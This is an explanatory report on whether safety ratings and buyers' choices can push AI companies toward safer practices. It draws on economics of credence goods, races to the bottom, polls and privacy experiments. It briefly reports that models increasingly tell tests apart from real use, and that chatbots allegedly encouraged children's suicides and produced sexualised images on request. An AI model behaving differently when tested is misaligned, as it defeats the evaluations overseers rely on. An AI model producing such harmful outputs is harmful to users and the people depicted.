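# Can consumers make AI companies safer? Safety ratings, buying decisions and corporate conduct

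## How could buyers push AI companies towards safety?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build large AI models and sell access to them. People use the models through chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and businesses build them into their own products. How risky a model is depends partly on the company's safety practices, the steps it takes to reduce that risk. These include testing before release, safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, outside audits and sometimes a delayed launch. They cost money and take time, so a company that skimps on them may release its models sooner.

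One proposal for making AI companies safer relies on their customers. An outside body publishes safety ratings, which are grades, scores or labels that compare companies or products on safety. Supporters expect the ratings to work in one of two ways. Buyers may switch to better-rated sellers, or companies may improve because a rating has exposed their conduct, whether or not any customers leave. People who argue for ratings often fail to separate these two effects, although the difference is important.

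### What the proponents want

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published its first AI Safety Index in December 2024. According to the press release, *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024), the institute's president, MIT professor Max Tegmark, wanted to give the public "a clear picture" of where the companies stood. When the next edition came out, *Top AI Companies Have ‘Unacceptable’ Risk Management, Studies Say* (Perrigo, 2025) quoted him as wanting people to see easily which companies were "walking the walk" as well as talking. The institute also posted a video of him on the need for a "race to the top" on safety.

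The "people" Tegmark mentions could be customers, but they could equally be voters, journalists or the companies' own staff. Much of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is advice to the nine companies it covers. It lists steps by which each could raise its score "with relatively modest effort". The steps for OpenAI include ending the leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Tegan Maharaj, who sat on the first panel of graders, argued for outside scrutiny, telling TIME that good intentions easily mislead "if nobody's holding you accountable".

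Buyers have a more explicit role in the plans of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that many parents know for its ratings of films and video games. In May 2026 it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests the AI products that children use and publishes the results. Dixon (2026), in *What we’ve learned from three years of testing AI*, says the goal is for AI companies to "race to the top on youth safety because the market demands it". Dixon writes that every AI company currently sets its own safety standard, and that regulators are not moving fast to set one for them.

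The institute models its work on car crash tests. Common Sense Media (2026) says crash ratings show consumers which cars are safe and give carmakers a clear standard to meet. Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, also cites pyjamas and hairdryers. After the Consumer Product Safety Commission began testing pyjamas for fire resistance, Reed writes, American deaths from burning children's clothes fell within a decade from one a week to two a year. Tougher standards from the testing organisation UL preceded a fall in electrocutions by hairdryer from 13 a year to one in seven years. These two examples support consumer ratings somewhat less well than crash tests do, because the commission is a federal agency and a minimum standard can keep a dangerous hairdryer off the shelf without any shopper comparing grades. Reed does call the institute's own work "evaluation,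 not regulation", and leaves binding rules to the states and the federal government.

Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that the institute starts with $20 million a year and that its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Common Sense Media says funders have no say in the research.

### Selection and change

The distinction between the two ways a rating can work comes from health care. *Connections between quality measurement and improvement* (Berwick, James and Coye, 2003) described two pathways from measuring quality to improving it. In the first, called selection, patients or others who choose on their behalf use the data to pick among competing providers. In the second, called change in the delivery of care, providers use the measurements to improve their own work.

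In AI, the selection route works through customers. For example, a parent reads that a chatbot scored badly on conversations about self-harm, cancels the subscription and switches to a competitor. In the change route, an executive at the low-scoring company reads the same report and orders a fix, either out of embarrassment or because they learned something new from it.

Berwick and colleagues defined their change pathway more narrowly than this report does. Bevan and Hamblin point out in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (2009) that it relies only on the provider's altruism and professionalism, so nobody outside the hospital need see the figures. They contrast it with a reputation pathway, drawn from the work of the health researcher Judith Hibbard, in which managers act because a public ranking makes them look bad. The two are hard to separate at AI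 companies, because a published index reaches engineers and newspapers at the same time, so this report uses "change pathway" to cover both.

Hibbard's experiment shows that a public rating can prompt hospitals to improve even if patients don't switch between them. Her team had a report that ranked 24 hospitals in Wisconsin on quality of care. They compared hospitals whose results were made public with hospitals whose managers received theirs privately, and with others that received nothing. According to Bevan and Hamblin, the publicly ranked hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve than the private group, so professional pride alone was not enough. Market shares did not change, as the hospitals' managers had expected, so selection by patients does not explain the extra effort either. An experiment on hospitals can't establish how AI firms would respond, but it does show that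 a rating can work without changing sales.

The selection and change routes are sometimes connected. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, a review of research from 2000 to 2020, links them through the provider's wish to keep or gain market share. Similarly, an AI company might tighten its safeguards because it fears that customers will leave, even if none have left yet.

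### What a buyer can judge, and whom the harm reaches

Safety is hard to shop for, and economists' categories of goods help explain why. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear only in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes and wine as respective examples. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them.

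A single AI model has qualities of all these kinds. Speed is a search quality, because anyone with a free trial can time the answers before paying. Reliability over a month is an experience quality, because subscribers learn only through use whether the model starts inventing references. Resistance to misuse by strangers is a credence quality, because subscribers never see how the model answers when somebody else asks it for help with a poison. A year without news of a poisoning is weak evidence that the model resists misuse, since perhaps nobody tried.

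*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) distinguishes two senses in which economists use "credence good". The paper itself deals with services such as car repairs and medical treatment, where the customer does not know what he needs and the better-informed seller can cheat him. Other economists use the term for goods with qualities that are hard to judge even after purchase. The usual examples concern how the good was produced, as with organic food or, in Dulleck and colleagues' list, tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. AI safety practices mostly fit this second sense. A customer may know that she wants a model whose maker tested it thoroughly, but the product looks the same to her whether or not the maker did.

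Advertising does not help buyers much in judging safety. Nelson argued in *Advertising as Information* that it gives buyers direct information about search qualities, which they can check before buying. Any customer can spot a false claim about speed within a minute, but hardly anyone can check a claim about preventing misuse, which makes it a credence quality. A rating is meant to turn that quality into something a buyer can look up before paying, though the buyer then has to trust the rater instead of the seller.

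An AI product can harm the person who chose it or someone else. A user may fall ill after a chatbot gives him bad medical advice. But if the chatbot helps him plan an attack on a neighbour, the victim is someone who neither bought nor used the product. Economists call this kind of third-party harm a negative externality. Both kinds of harm have already come up in practice. Duffy mentions families who have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots encouraged their children's suicides, and also the sexualised images of women and children that xAI's chatbot Grok shared when users asked for them.

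Third-party harm and credence qualities are different problems. Bad medical advice harms the user, who may never find out if he doesn't check with a doctor. If he does learn that a product endangers him, he has a selfish reason to switch. When the product endangers only other people, he has to care about strangers to switch, and a few buyers will want a model that helps them do damage. An engineered epidemic would endanger buyers as well as strangers, but cancelling one subscription hardly changes the odds of an epidemic, so buyers have almost no selfish reason to switch in that case either.

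When a child uses an AI product, the parent who pays for it or permits it is not the user, but most parents care about harm to the child at least as much as harm to themselves. This is probably part of why people who hope for a market in safety have focused on youth products.

### Who the buyers are

"Buyers" covers people in very different positions. Free users pay nothing, but their numbers matter to a company that sells advertising or hopes to turn them into subscribers. Subscribers pay a regular fee and can cancel. Businesses buy for their staff, often under contract, and the employees who use the product may have had no say in the choice. Developers usually pay by usage and build their own products on a model, so a teenager using a homework app may not know which company's model it runs on.

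Governments are unusual customers because they also write the rules that AI companies must follow. Not all of them want what a safety rating rewards. The 2026 Index flagged the industry's turn to military work as an emerging risk of harm, but a defence ministry may want to buy AI for military use.

Within each group, the buyers who matter to the seller are the marginal ones, those close to switching, because their preferences affect its revenue. A customer who would stay no matter what exerts no pressure through the selection route, however much she worries about safety.

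### The five links

For the selection route to change what a company does, five things have to hold:

1. A valid rating exists.
2. The buyer sees it.
3. The buyer cares about it.
4. The buyer can switch.
5. The revenue that the company loses exceeds the cost of the safety practice.

The order is close to what the political scientist Archon Fung called the transparency action cycle. *Exploring the transparency mechanism and evaluating the effect of public reporting*, the protocol for a trial on medical prescribing, describes it as a cycle in which people who use the information change their behaviour first, and the organisations that disclosed it then respond to improve their competitive position.

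A rating is valid if better scores go with lower risk. This is harder to achieve for a chatbot than for a car. Duffy notes that AI tools have many different uses and often gain capabilities, and so perhaps new risks, from one week or month to the next. A grade can therefore describe a version that is no longer sold.

Attentive buyers are those who both know a rating and take it into account. *Effect of Publicly Reporting Performance Data of Medicine Use on Injection Use*, a study in which patients could read doctors' prescribing figures on bulletin boards and in brochures, notes that patients will use such information to choose a doctor only if they understand it and think it important. Patients who like injections will not avoid a doctor because of a high injection rate. Similarly, an AI user who finds safeguards a nuisance might see a low safety score as a reason to choose a product.

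Switching products can mean spending money or time, losing data, or changing habits. A subscriber may lose a long history of conversations, and a developer may have to rewrite and retest software. Buyers also need a better company to switch to. No company in the 2026 Index scored above C- on existential safety, which concerns the danger of losing control of very capable AI, so a buyer who cares most about that has few good options.

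Each link affects only the buyers who remain after the earlier ones, so the number shrinks at every step. In an invented example, a company has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. One in five sees the rating, a quarter of those care enough to act, and a fifth of those can readily switch. That leaves 10,000 people, who pay $2.4 million a year between them. A safety practice that costs $3 million a year would cost more than their subscriptions bring in, even though 50,000 subscribers saw the rating and cared enough to act.

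The change route still needs the rating, but buyers don't have to see it, care about it or be able to switch. Someone else has to see it and care, such as a manager, employee, journalist or lawmaker. Instead of lost sales, the company weighs the cost of the safety practice against embarrassment, trouble in hiring, the prospect of regulation, or its own staff's wish to do the job properly.

This makes the change route easier to start, but companies can also ignore it more easily. A company loses revenue when customers leave, whatever its managers think of the rating, but it may lose nothing by ignoring bad press. Managers who want to improve may also fail, and Berwick and colleagues listed organisations' limited capacity to lead improvement among the main barriers. Bevan and Hamblin report Hibbard's hypothesis that a measurement system has an effect only if it ranks providers, reaches a wide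 public, makes sense to that public, and is followed by later reports that show who has improved.

A rating's validity matters at least as much on this route, because a company that wants only a good grade will do whatever raises it. Bevan and Hamblin found evidence that some English ambulance services gamed their public star ratings, which depended on how quickly they reached emergency calls.

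## When does it pay a company to be safer?

Economists who study product safety usually start from a market in which everyone knows the risks. Buyers in such a market refuse dangerous products or pay less for them, so a company can charge more for a safer product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the standard conclusion that if markets work well and both sides have perfect information about a product's expected harm, companies should invest as much in safety as is best for society. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and they argue that AI is far from this ideal.

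In the ideal market, a company picks the level of safety at which the cost of safety plus the expected harm to the user is lowest. Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 100 chance each year of costing its user $1,000, perhaps through bad financial advice. The expected harm is $10, so a user who knows the odds will pay $10 a year less for it than for a harmless but otherwise identical chatbot. A safeguard that cuts the chance to 1 in 500 reduces the expected harm to $2, so the company can charge $8 more. If the safeguard costs $5 per user, the company adds it and keeps $3. If it costs $12, the company leaves it out, and the user wouldn't want to pay for it either.

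For this to work, buyers have to know the risk, the company has to know it too, and all of the harm has to fall on the buyer. AI products don't fully meet any of these conditions.

### Hidden quality and reputation

George Akerlof's *The Market for “Lemons”* (1970) showed how good products can disappear from a market when only sellers know their quality. Buyers of used cars can't tell which ones are sound, so they offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they leave the market, the average car gets worse, buyers offer less, and owners of the better remaining cars leave too.

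An AI company chooses how safe to make its product, whereas Akerlof's sellers could not change the car they had, but hidden quality has much the same effect in both markets. Suppose half of all chatbots have the $5 safeguard and users can't tell which. They expect $6 of harm from any chatbot, the average of $2 with it and $10 without, and pay the same price for all of them. A company that drops the safeguard saves $5 per user and can still charge that price. Every other company has the same reason to drop it. Once they all have, users expect $10 of harm and pay less, although they would gladly have paid for a safeguard they could see.

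Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers can't check either. Even specialists struggle to explain why a neural network made a particular decision, but the seller still knows much more than the buyer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers know and outsiders mostly don't: the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal tests.

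Even so, the seller doesn't fully know how safe its product is. Bengio and colleagues write that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish the two. A company that trusts its tests too much will spend too little on safety without meaning to cheat anyone.

Repeat business is the classic incentive for sellers to maintain quality that buyers can't inspect. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued that a seller will maintain this quality if its future business is worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. The price therefore has to stay above cost, because a seller who only breaks even loses nothing when customers leave. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), Carl Shapiro explained that a newcomer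 has to sell good products at the price of poor ones until buyers learn the difference, and the premium it earns later makes up for those early losses.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company can save $50 million by cutting short its tests before a launch. Customers pay it an extra $20 million a year because of its reputation, and at a discount rate of 10% that premium is worth $200 million today. If customers were certain to find out about the shortened tests and stop paying the premium, the company would make more money by testing in full. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that they find out, the expected loss is $40 million, so cutting the tests short is more profitable. The two choices are equally profitable when the chance is 1 in 4.

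Reputation therefore protects the qualities that subscribers notice in use better than it protects credence qualities such as resistance to misuse, where the chance of discovering a failure may be close to zero without outside testing. Askell and colleagues also point out that waiting for failures to come to light leaves buyers and the public exposed in the meantime, and that some failures could be irreversible. A rating could help by making customers more likely to learn of a weakness before it causes harm.

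### Why companies can stay silent

A safe company could also publish its test results. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, showed that this ought to force every other company to publish too.

Suppose five companies have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each can prove its score at no cost, and buyers know that every company has a score. If all five kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, which is 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 publish. Buyers now know that a silent company has 1, 2 or 3, so they assume 2, and the company with 3 publishes. That brings the average of the silent companies down to 1.5, so the company with 2 publishes as well. Only the worst company has nothing to gain from publishing, and buyers can infer its score from its silence, so all five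 scores become known without a law or a rating agency.

The argument depends on buyers treating silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were correct on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

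In the example of the five companies, suppose buyers are a little too trusting and always assume a silent company scores 2.5. The companies that score 3, 4 and 5 publish, but the company that scores 2 now does better by keeping quiet, as does the company that scores 1, so the process stops there. Buyers overrate the two silent companies by one point on average.

A laboratory game can't show how suspicious AI customers are. But the feedback that might have taught the game's receivers to be more suspicious is scarce in AI, where subscribers seldom learn what a company withheld. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A rating agency could help by giving a company no marks for tests it won't publish.

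AI companies also have innocent reasons to be silent, so even a suspicious buyer can't easily tell what their silence means. Bengio and colleagues accept that a company may hold back details of its training data to protect intellectual property, keep a competitive advantage or make its model more secure, but note that the same silence can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Buyers also have little reason to pay more for a published safety claim they can't verify. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that outsiders had made few assessments of whether companies kept to their own safety frameworks, the documents that set out how a company will manage severe risks, and that no standardised external audits existed.

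### One company's sum

Even when buyers know how safe a product is, the company has to weigh the cost of safety against the profit it would lose if customers left. For example, a hypothetical company has 10 million subscribers, each worth $120 a year in profit, and is considering a safety practice that costs $50 million a year. A public rating would show whether the company had adopted the practice, and a fifth of the subscribers who pay attention to the rating would leave if it hadn't.

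| Attentive subscribers | Subscribers who would leave | Profit at risk each year | Cost of the practice | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (500,000) | 100,000 | $12 million | $50 million | Skip |
| 50% (5 million) | 1 million | $120 million | $50 million | Adopt |

At a profit of $120 per subscriber, the $50 million practice breaks even if it keeps about 417,000 people, or 4.2% of all subscribers, from leaving. If only a fifth of attentive subscribers would leave without it, about 21% of subscribers must be attentive for the company to break even. If half would leave, 8.3% is enough. Making it easier to switch can therefore strengthen the company's incentive as much as making more people aware of the rating.

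If adopting the practice also won 200,000 subscribers from worse-rated rivals, they would be worth another $24 million. That would bring the total in the 5% case to $36 million, still less than the cost.

The $120 is profit, not revenue, because a company that loses a subscriber also stops paying to run the model for that person. Some heavy users may cost more than they pay, so losing them would save the company money. Testing a model costs roughly the same however many people use it, so a company with 1 million subscribers would break even only if 42% of them were ready to leave, while a company with 100 million would need 0.4%. On these numbers, customers can push a large company to adopt a practice that a small rival would skip.

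This calculation leaves out harm to third parties. Suppose that skipping the practice also does $1 billion of harm a year to people who never bought the product. In the 5% case, the company still compares $12 million with $50 million and skips the practice, even though it would prevent harm worth twenty times its cost. The harm affects the decision only if subscribers leave because of it or if someone, such as a court or regulator, makes the company pay for it.

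AI products can harm people other than those who buy or use them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI-generated sexual images of people who never consented, which harm the people depicted. Askell and colleagues mention software that predicts whether people accused of crimes will reoffend, whose biases hurt the accused rather than the buyer. They also report that Microsoft asked for regulation requiring firms to invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition. Without regulation or liability, a firm that wants to prevent misuse may find that the safeguards cost more than they bring in.

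Lawsuits could make companies pay for some of this harm, though Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing liability law is adequate. A victim may be unable to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and several companies may share responsibility for one product. Askell and colleagues add in a footnote that a company can't pay out more than it has, which matters when the harm is very large. If a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $50 million.

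### The cost of falling behind

The practice may take time as well as money, and Askell and colleagues think that competition makes delay especially harmful to a company in AI. The first company to develop a new kind of system can keep its methods secret, retain customers through switching costs, and secure hardware, data and researchers before they become scarce. Being careful can also make a product less capable or lead the company not to build a profitable one.

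Suppose the invented company's safety practice delays its next model by two months, and a rival uses the time to take a million of its subscribers for a year. The lost subscriptions add $120 million to the cost of the practice, for a total of $170 million. Even if half its subscribers know the rating and take it into account, the company would lose only $120 million by skipping the practice, so it skips it.

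The rival can make the same calculation. A company that speeds up by cutting safety work improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut safety work too. Askell and colleagues take this "race to the bottom" from earlier work by Armstrong and others. Once every company has cut back, they are all in roughly the same position as before, but their products are riskier. The companies may dislike this outcome, but none of them gains by slowing down alone.

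Drug companies also gain from being first, but they don't race to the bottom as much. Askell and colleagues say the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

The authors acknowledge weak points in their argument. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its experience of the market and wait for the rules to settle, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If the same is true in AI, speed is worth less and companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for it. The authors describe their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. They also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this, because employees and investors often care about the harm a product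 does.

Seven years later, Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first, and that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. They do not estimate how much share it would lose, which is what the company in the example most needs to know. They also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, so competition has not stopped all such spending. Evidence on how well these measures work in the long run is limited.

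### When businesses buy the model

Many people use a language model through another company's product, and that company has its own reputation to protect. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a market in which one provider sells access to its model to several competing client firms. His example is travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider has no liability and loses no reputation.

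The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in the model's safety, for example by collecting more training data.
2. Each client firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee.
3. Each client firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The client firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

Tsoy solves the game backwards because players anticipate later steps when they make each choice. Safety affects the client firm's cost per unit, which is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where k is the amount of safety data the client collects and n is the amount the provider collects. With a perfectly trained model, the cost would be a, and b measures how much accidents cost the firm when training falls short. The exponent β describes how quickly accidents decline as the data grow. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because they are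 less relevant to the client's task.

Each client firm has a target for total safety and makes up any gap between that target and what the provider has done. If the provider does more, the client firms do less, but the total never falls. The target rises with b, so a rating that made customers react more strongly to accidents would lead client firms to invest more in safety. When β is 1, doubling b raises the target by about 41%.

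The client firms tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from other agencies. That business is a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry. Tsoy's formulas imply that, with five client firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on his scale from 0 to 1), a firm gains 2.3 times as much from lowering its own costs as the industry does. With β at 1, the firm's safety target is about 53% above the level that would maximise industry profits.

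In this five-firm example, the firms still invest slightly less in safety than the level Tsoy calculates is best for the industry and its customers together. Even that benchmark leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Competition can also work against safety, because it reduces the client firms' profits and therefore the return on making a product safer.

The provider's safety work benefits every client firm, but the provider earns money from it only through fees, and bargaining limits those fees to part of what the work is worth to the clients. Suppose the provider and its clients have equal bargaining power, the clients pay a flat subscription, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the clients still add some safety training themselves, the provider collects only about a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profits. The clients would be willing to pay jointly for more,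 but each negotiates alone. The provider does not always invest too little, because if it does so much safety work that the clients add none, their rivalry raises what they will pay for a safer model, which can offset the provider's limited share of the gains.

These results apply to a limited range of harms. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and looks at smaller errors that become rarer as a company adds training data. He also assumes that investing in safety never makes the AI model less useful, which leaves out customers who see safeguards as a nuisance. He counts harm to third parties only if it leads to a fine or a damaged reputation for the client firm. Tsoy sketches a version with several providers, in which competition lowers their fees and leaves safety investment unchanged. But a company in that version loses nothing by launching late, so providers have no reason to race to release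 first, and the version doesn't address the worry that Askell and colleagues raised.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied a similar chain in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* and found that a weak rule can make products less safe. A general-purpose developer builds a model to some level of safety, and a specialist makes it safer for a particular use. They agree in advance how to share the revenue. In the simplest version, what buyers pay rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product.

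With the costs and revenue from the paper's example and an even split, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.4, the developer can stop investing in safety because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. The specialist still earns a small profit by complying, so it does the minimum. The finished product comes out at 0.4, a fifth less safe than with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of this simple game in which the two companies share the revenue, some weak rule of this kind backfires. A rating that set a pass mark for finished apps and ignored the models inside them might have the same effect, if failing it ruined an app's sales.

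Tsoy does not find this effect. In his model, a minimum standard for either side never reduces total safety investment, though a very strict one can make the technology unprofitable. He attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining. The timing of the deal probably matters too. Laufer's developer decides how much to invest after securing its share of the revenue, whereas Tsoy's provider invests first and then negotiates a fee with clients who can see what they are getting. Both papers are theoretical, so neither shows which kind of contract is more common.

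Laufer and colleagues also found that well-chosen rules can leave both companies better off. In their example, buyers reward every improvement in safety, yet requiring a minimum of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist still doubles the safety of the finished product and raises both companies' profits. The companies can't achieve this through a promise alone, because once the developer has invested, the specialist earns more by doing less than it agreed to. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation.

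## Do people who say they want safe AI choose it?

Laufer and colleagues assume that buyers pay more for a safer product. Opinion polls from September 2026 make this look plausible, at least in the United States. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The same share thought it was more important for the country to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% thought staying ahead was more important. More than half (55%) thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad.

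Ten days later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it. Respondents tended not to expect companies to manage AI responsibly by themselves.

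These questions are all about what companies or governments should do, not whether the respondent would pay $5 a month more for a safer chatbot, put up with a slower one, or give up the one they use. Quinnipiac's respondents did accept a downside, slower development, but the whole country would share it.

People also favour safety when researchers make them choose between kinds of rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) showed respondents hypothetical proposals that prioritised either innovation or safety and relied on either public oversight or company self-regulation. Respondents generally preferred safety and public oversight, whether the AI was for the workplace, policing or warfare. This is good evidence that people want rules for AI companies, but they can want those rules without planning to stop using their current provider. Meanwhile, Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, published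 in August 2026, reported that 24% of Americans used AI tools "often", up from 17% the previous autumn.

### Why people pick a chatbot

Users rarely give safety as their first reason for choosing a chatbot. In *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), 14 of 21 participants named popularity as a main reason, 12 named how well the tool suited their needs, and 7 named price. One participant reasoned that ChatGPT has so many users that any trouble with it would affect everyone else too.

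That participant treated popularity as a sign of safety. This is understandable, since she can't check safety herself, but the other users can't either. If many people reason this way, worry about safety will help the market leader, whatever its safety practices. Another participant said that openness about measures such as encryption would count in a company's favour, but had not seen it from any AI company.

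*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rated its suitability for work tasks, the quality of its answers and word of mouth highly as reasons for adopting it. ChatGPT users cared more about the interface and how well it fitted into their work than about whether it gave better answers than a rival.

Zou (2026), who works at a company called Profound, reports a much larger survey in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. It covered 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Google's Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%.

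Zou also asked respondents to rank providers by trust, and trust did not follow market share. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. Yet Claude had a small fraction of the market leader's users.

Trust may still bring in some customers. Among Claude's users, 76% ranked it as one of their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou thinks people come to trust Claude by using it, but she accepts that people who already trusted it may have been more likely to sign up. The ranking also measures people's impression of the company, which may have little to do with its safety practices.

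None of these surveys reports how many users have heard of any AI safety rating, or how much a rating would matter to them compared with price, quality and habit. This is a serious gap because the selection route can't work unless buyers notice ratings. The closest figure is from Zou, who found that roughly 60% of users did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. That is probably easier to find out than a company's grade for managing catastrophic risk.

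### What people pay for privacy

People should be more likely to choose an AI product for its privacy than for most kinds of safety, because a leak hurts the user herself. Zou asked each respondent to choose six times between two hypothetical AI plans, or to take neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people at the company read the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether the answers contained sponsored content.

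Zou varied these features independently, so she could estimate each one's effect on the choice and convert it into dollars. Adding $1 to the monthly price made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan. Ruling out human readers made them 11.6 points more likely to choose it, which is equivalent to a price cut of $11.20 a month.

| Feature | Value per month | Main reason for the choice |
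|---|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Price | – | 38% |

For highly sensitive tasks, people valued keeping human readers out at $15.24. But these plans differed in only four ways, so people never had to weigh privacy against better answers or their habit of using ChatGPT. Zou also left out the choices in which people took neither plan, so the values apply only to people willing to take one of them.

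More than 80% of the same people were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% reported ever paying for a plan with better privacy. Some of the others may have relied on free protections, such as deleting their history or using temporary chats, so not paying doesn't prove that they didn't care.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) examined separately whether people would pay for AI agents and how much they would pay. People with more trust in AI were more likely to be willing to pay (odds ratio 1.52 for a monthly fee), but among those who would pay, trust had no significant link with the amount. If the same is true of trust in a particular company, a reputation for safety would win it more paying customers without letting it charge each of them more. The median monthly payment was $8.99 for help at work and only $2 for mental health and emotional support,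 where bad advice could seriously harm the user.

### Paying for a guarantee

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with real money in which 610 participants chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised one worth 35 (50 coins were worth a dollar). To get the personalised basket, they had to submit personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and cost them 30 coins. Some knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. Control groups faced the same possible loss from a lottery instead of a leak.

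When participants knew the odds, about half chose the AI, whether or not their data could leak. When they knew only the range, 56% of the control group chose it, compared with 42% of those who had submitted data about their preferences and 34% of those who had submitted their gender, age and income. The threat of a leak put people off only when they didn't know exactly how likely it was. A rating that told people the risk might therefore make them more willing to use AI, even if the risk was fairly high.

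Participants then bid for a label that would rule out a leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much got the label at that price, so participants did best by bidding what the label was worth to them. The label was worth at most 15 coins, because at any higher price a participant would do better with the standard basket. Yet people who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, while those who had avoided it bid 13.6. Users who knew the risk was 30% bid 17.3, although they faced an average loss of 9 coins.

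Privacy may not be why they overpaid. People in the control groups bid about as much to escape the lottery, although they faced no risk of a leak. Bids could range from 0 to 30, so participants who were unsure and picked a number near the middle would also have bid close to 15. The amounts were also small, as 17.7 coins is about 35 cents.

A guarantee is also worth more than a good grade. The label cut the risk of a leak from 30% to zero, which saved the buyer 9 coins on average and let her stop thinking about leaks. A better grade might mean a risk of 20% instead of 30%, which would save only 3 coins on average, leave her with some worry and require her to trust the grader. Erlei and colleagues say their perfect, fully trusted label gives an upper bound on what verified labels can achieve. No rater could honestly promise that a chatbot will never cause harm.

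In the second round, 80% of the people who had bought the label used the AI, compared with 43% of the rest. Participants whose data had leaked in the first round were also more likely than others to use it. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because only people who had chosen the AI could suffer a leak, and they presumably already liked it more. Still, the leak doesn't seem to have deterred many of them.

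### When users can feel the safeguard

Users can't see most safety practices, but they notice when a chatbot refuses a request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared several ways of responding and found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. The chatbot's way of responding accounted for about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgements, while whether the user in the scenario had good or bad intentions accounted for only 0.04%. A company that refuses more dangerous requests may therefore annoy users even when the refusals are justified.

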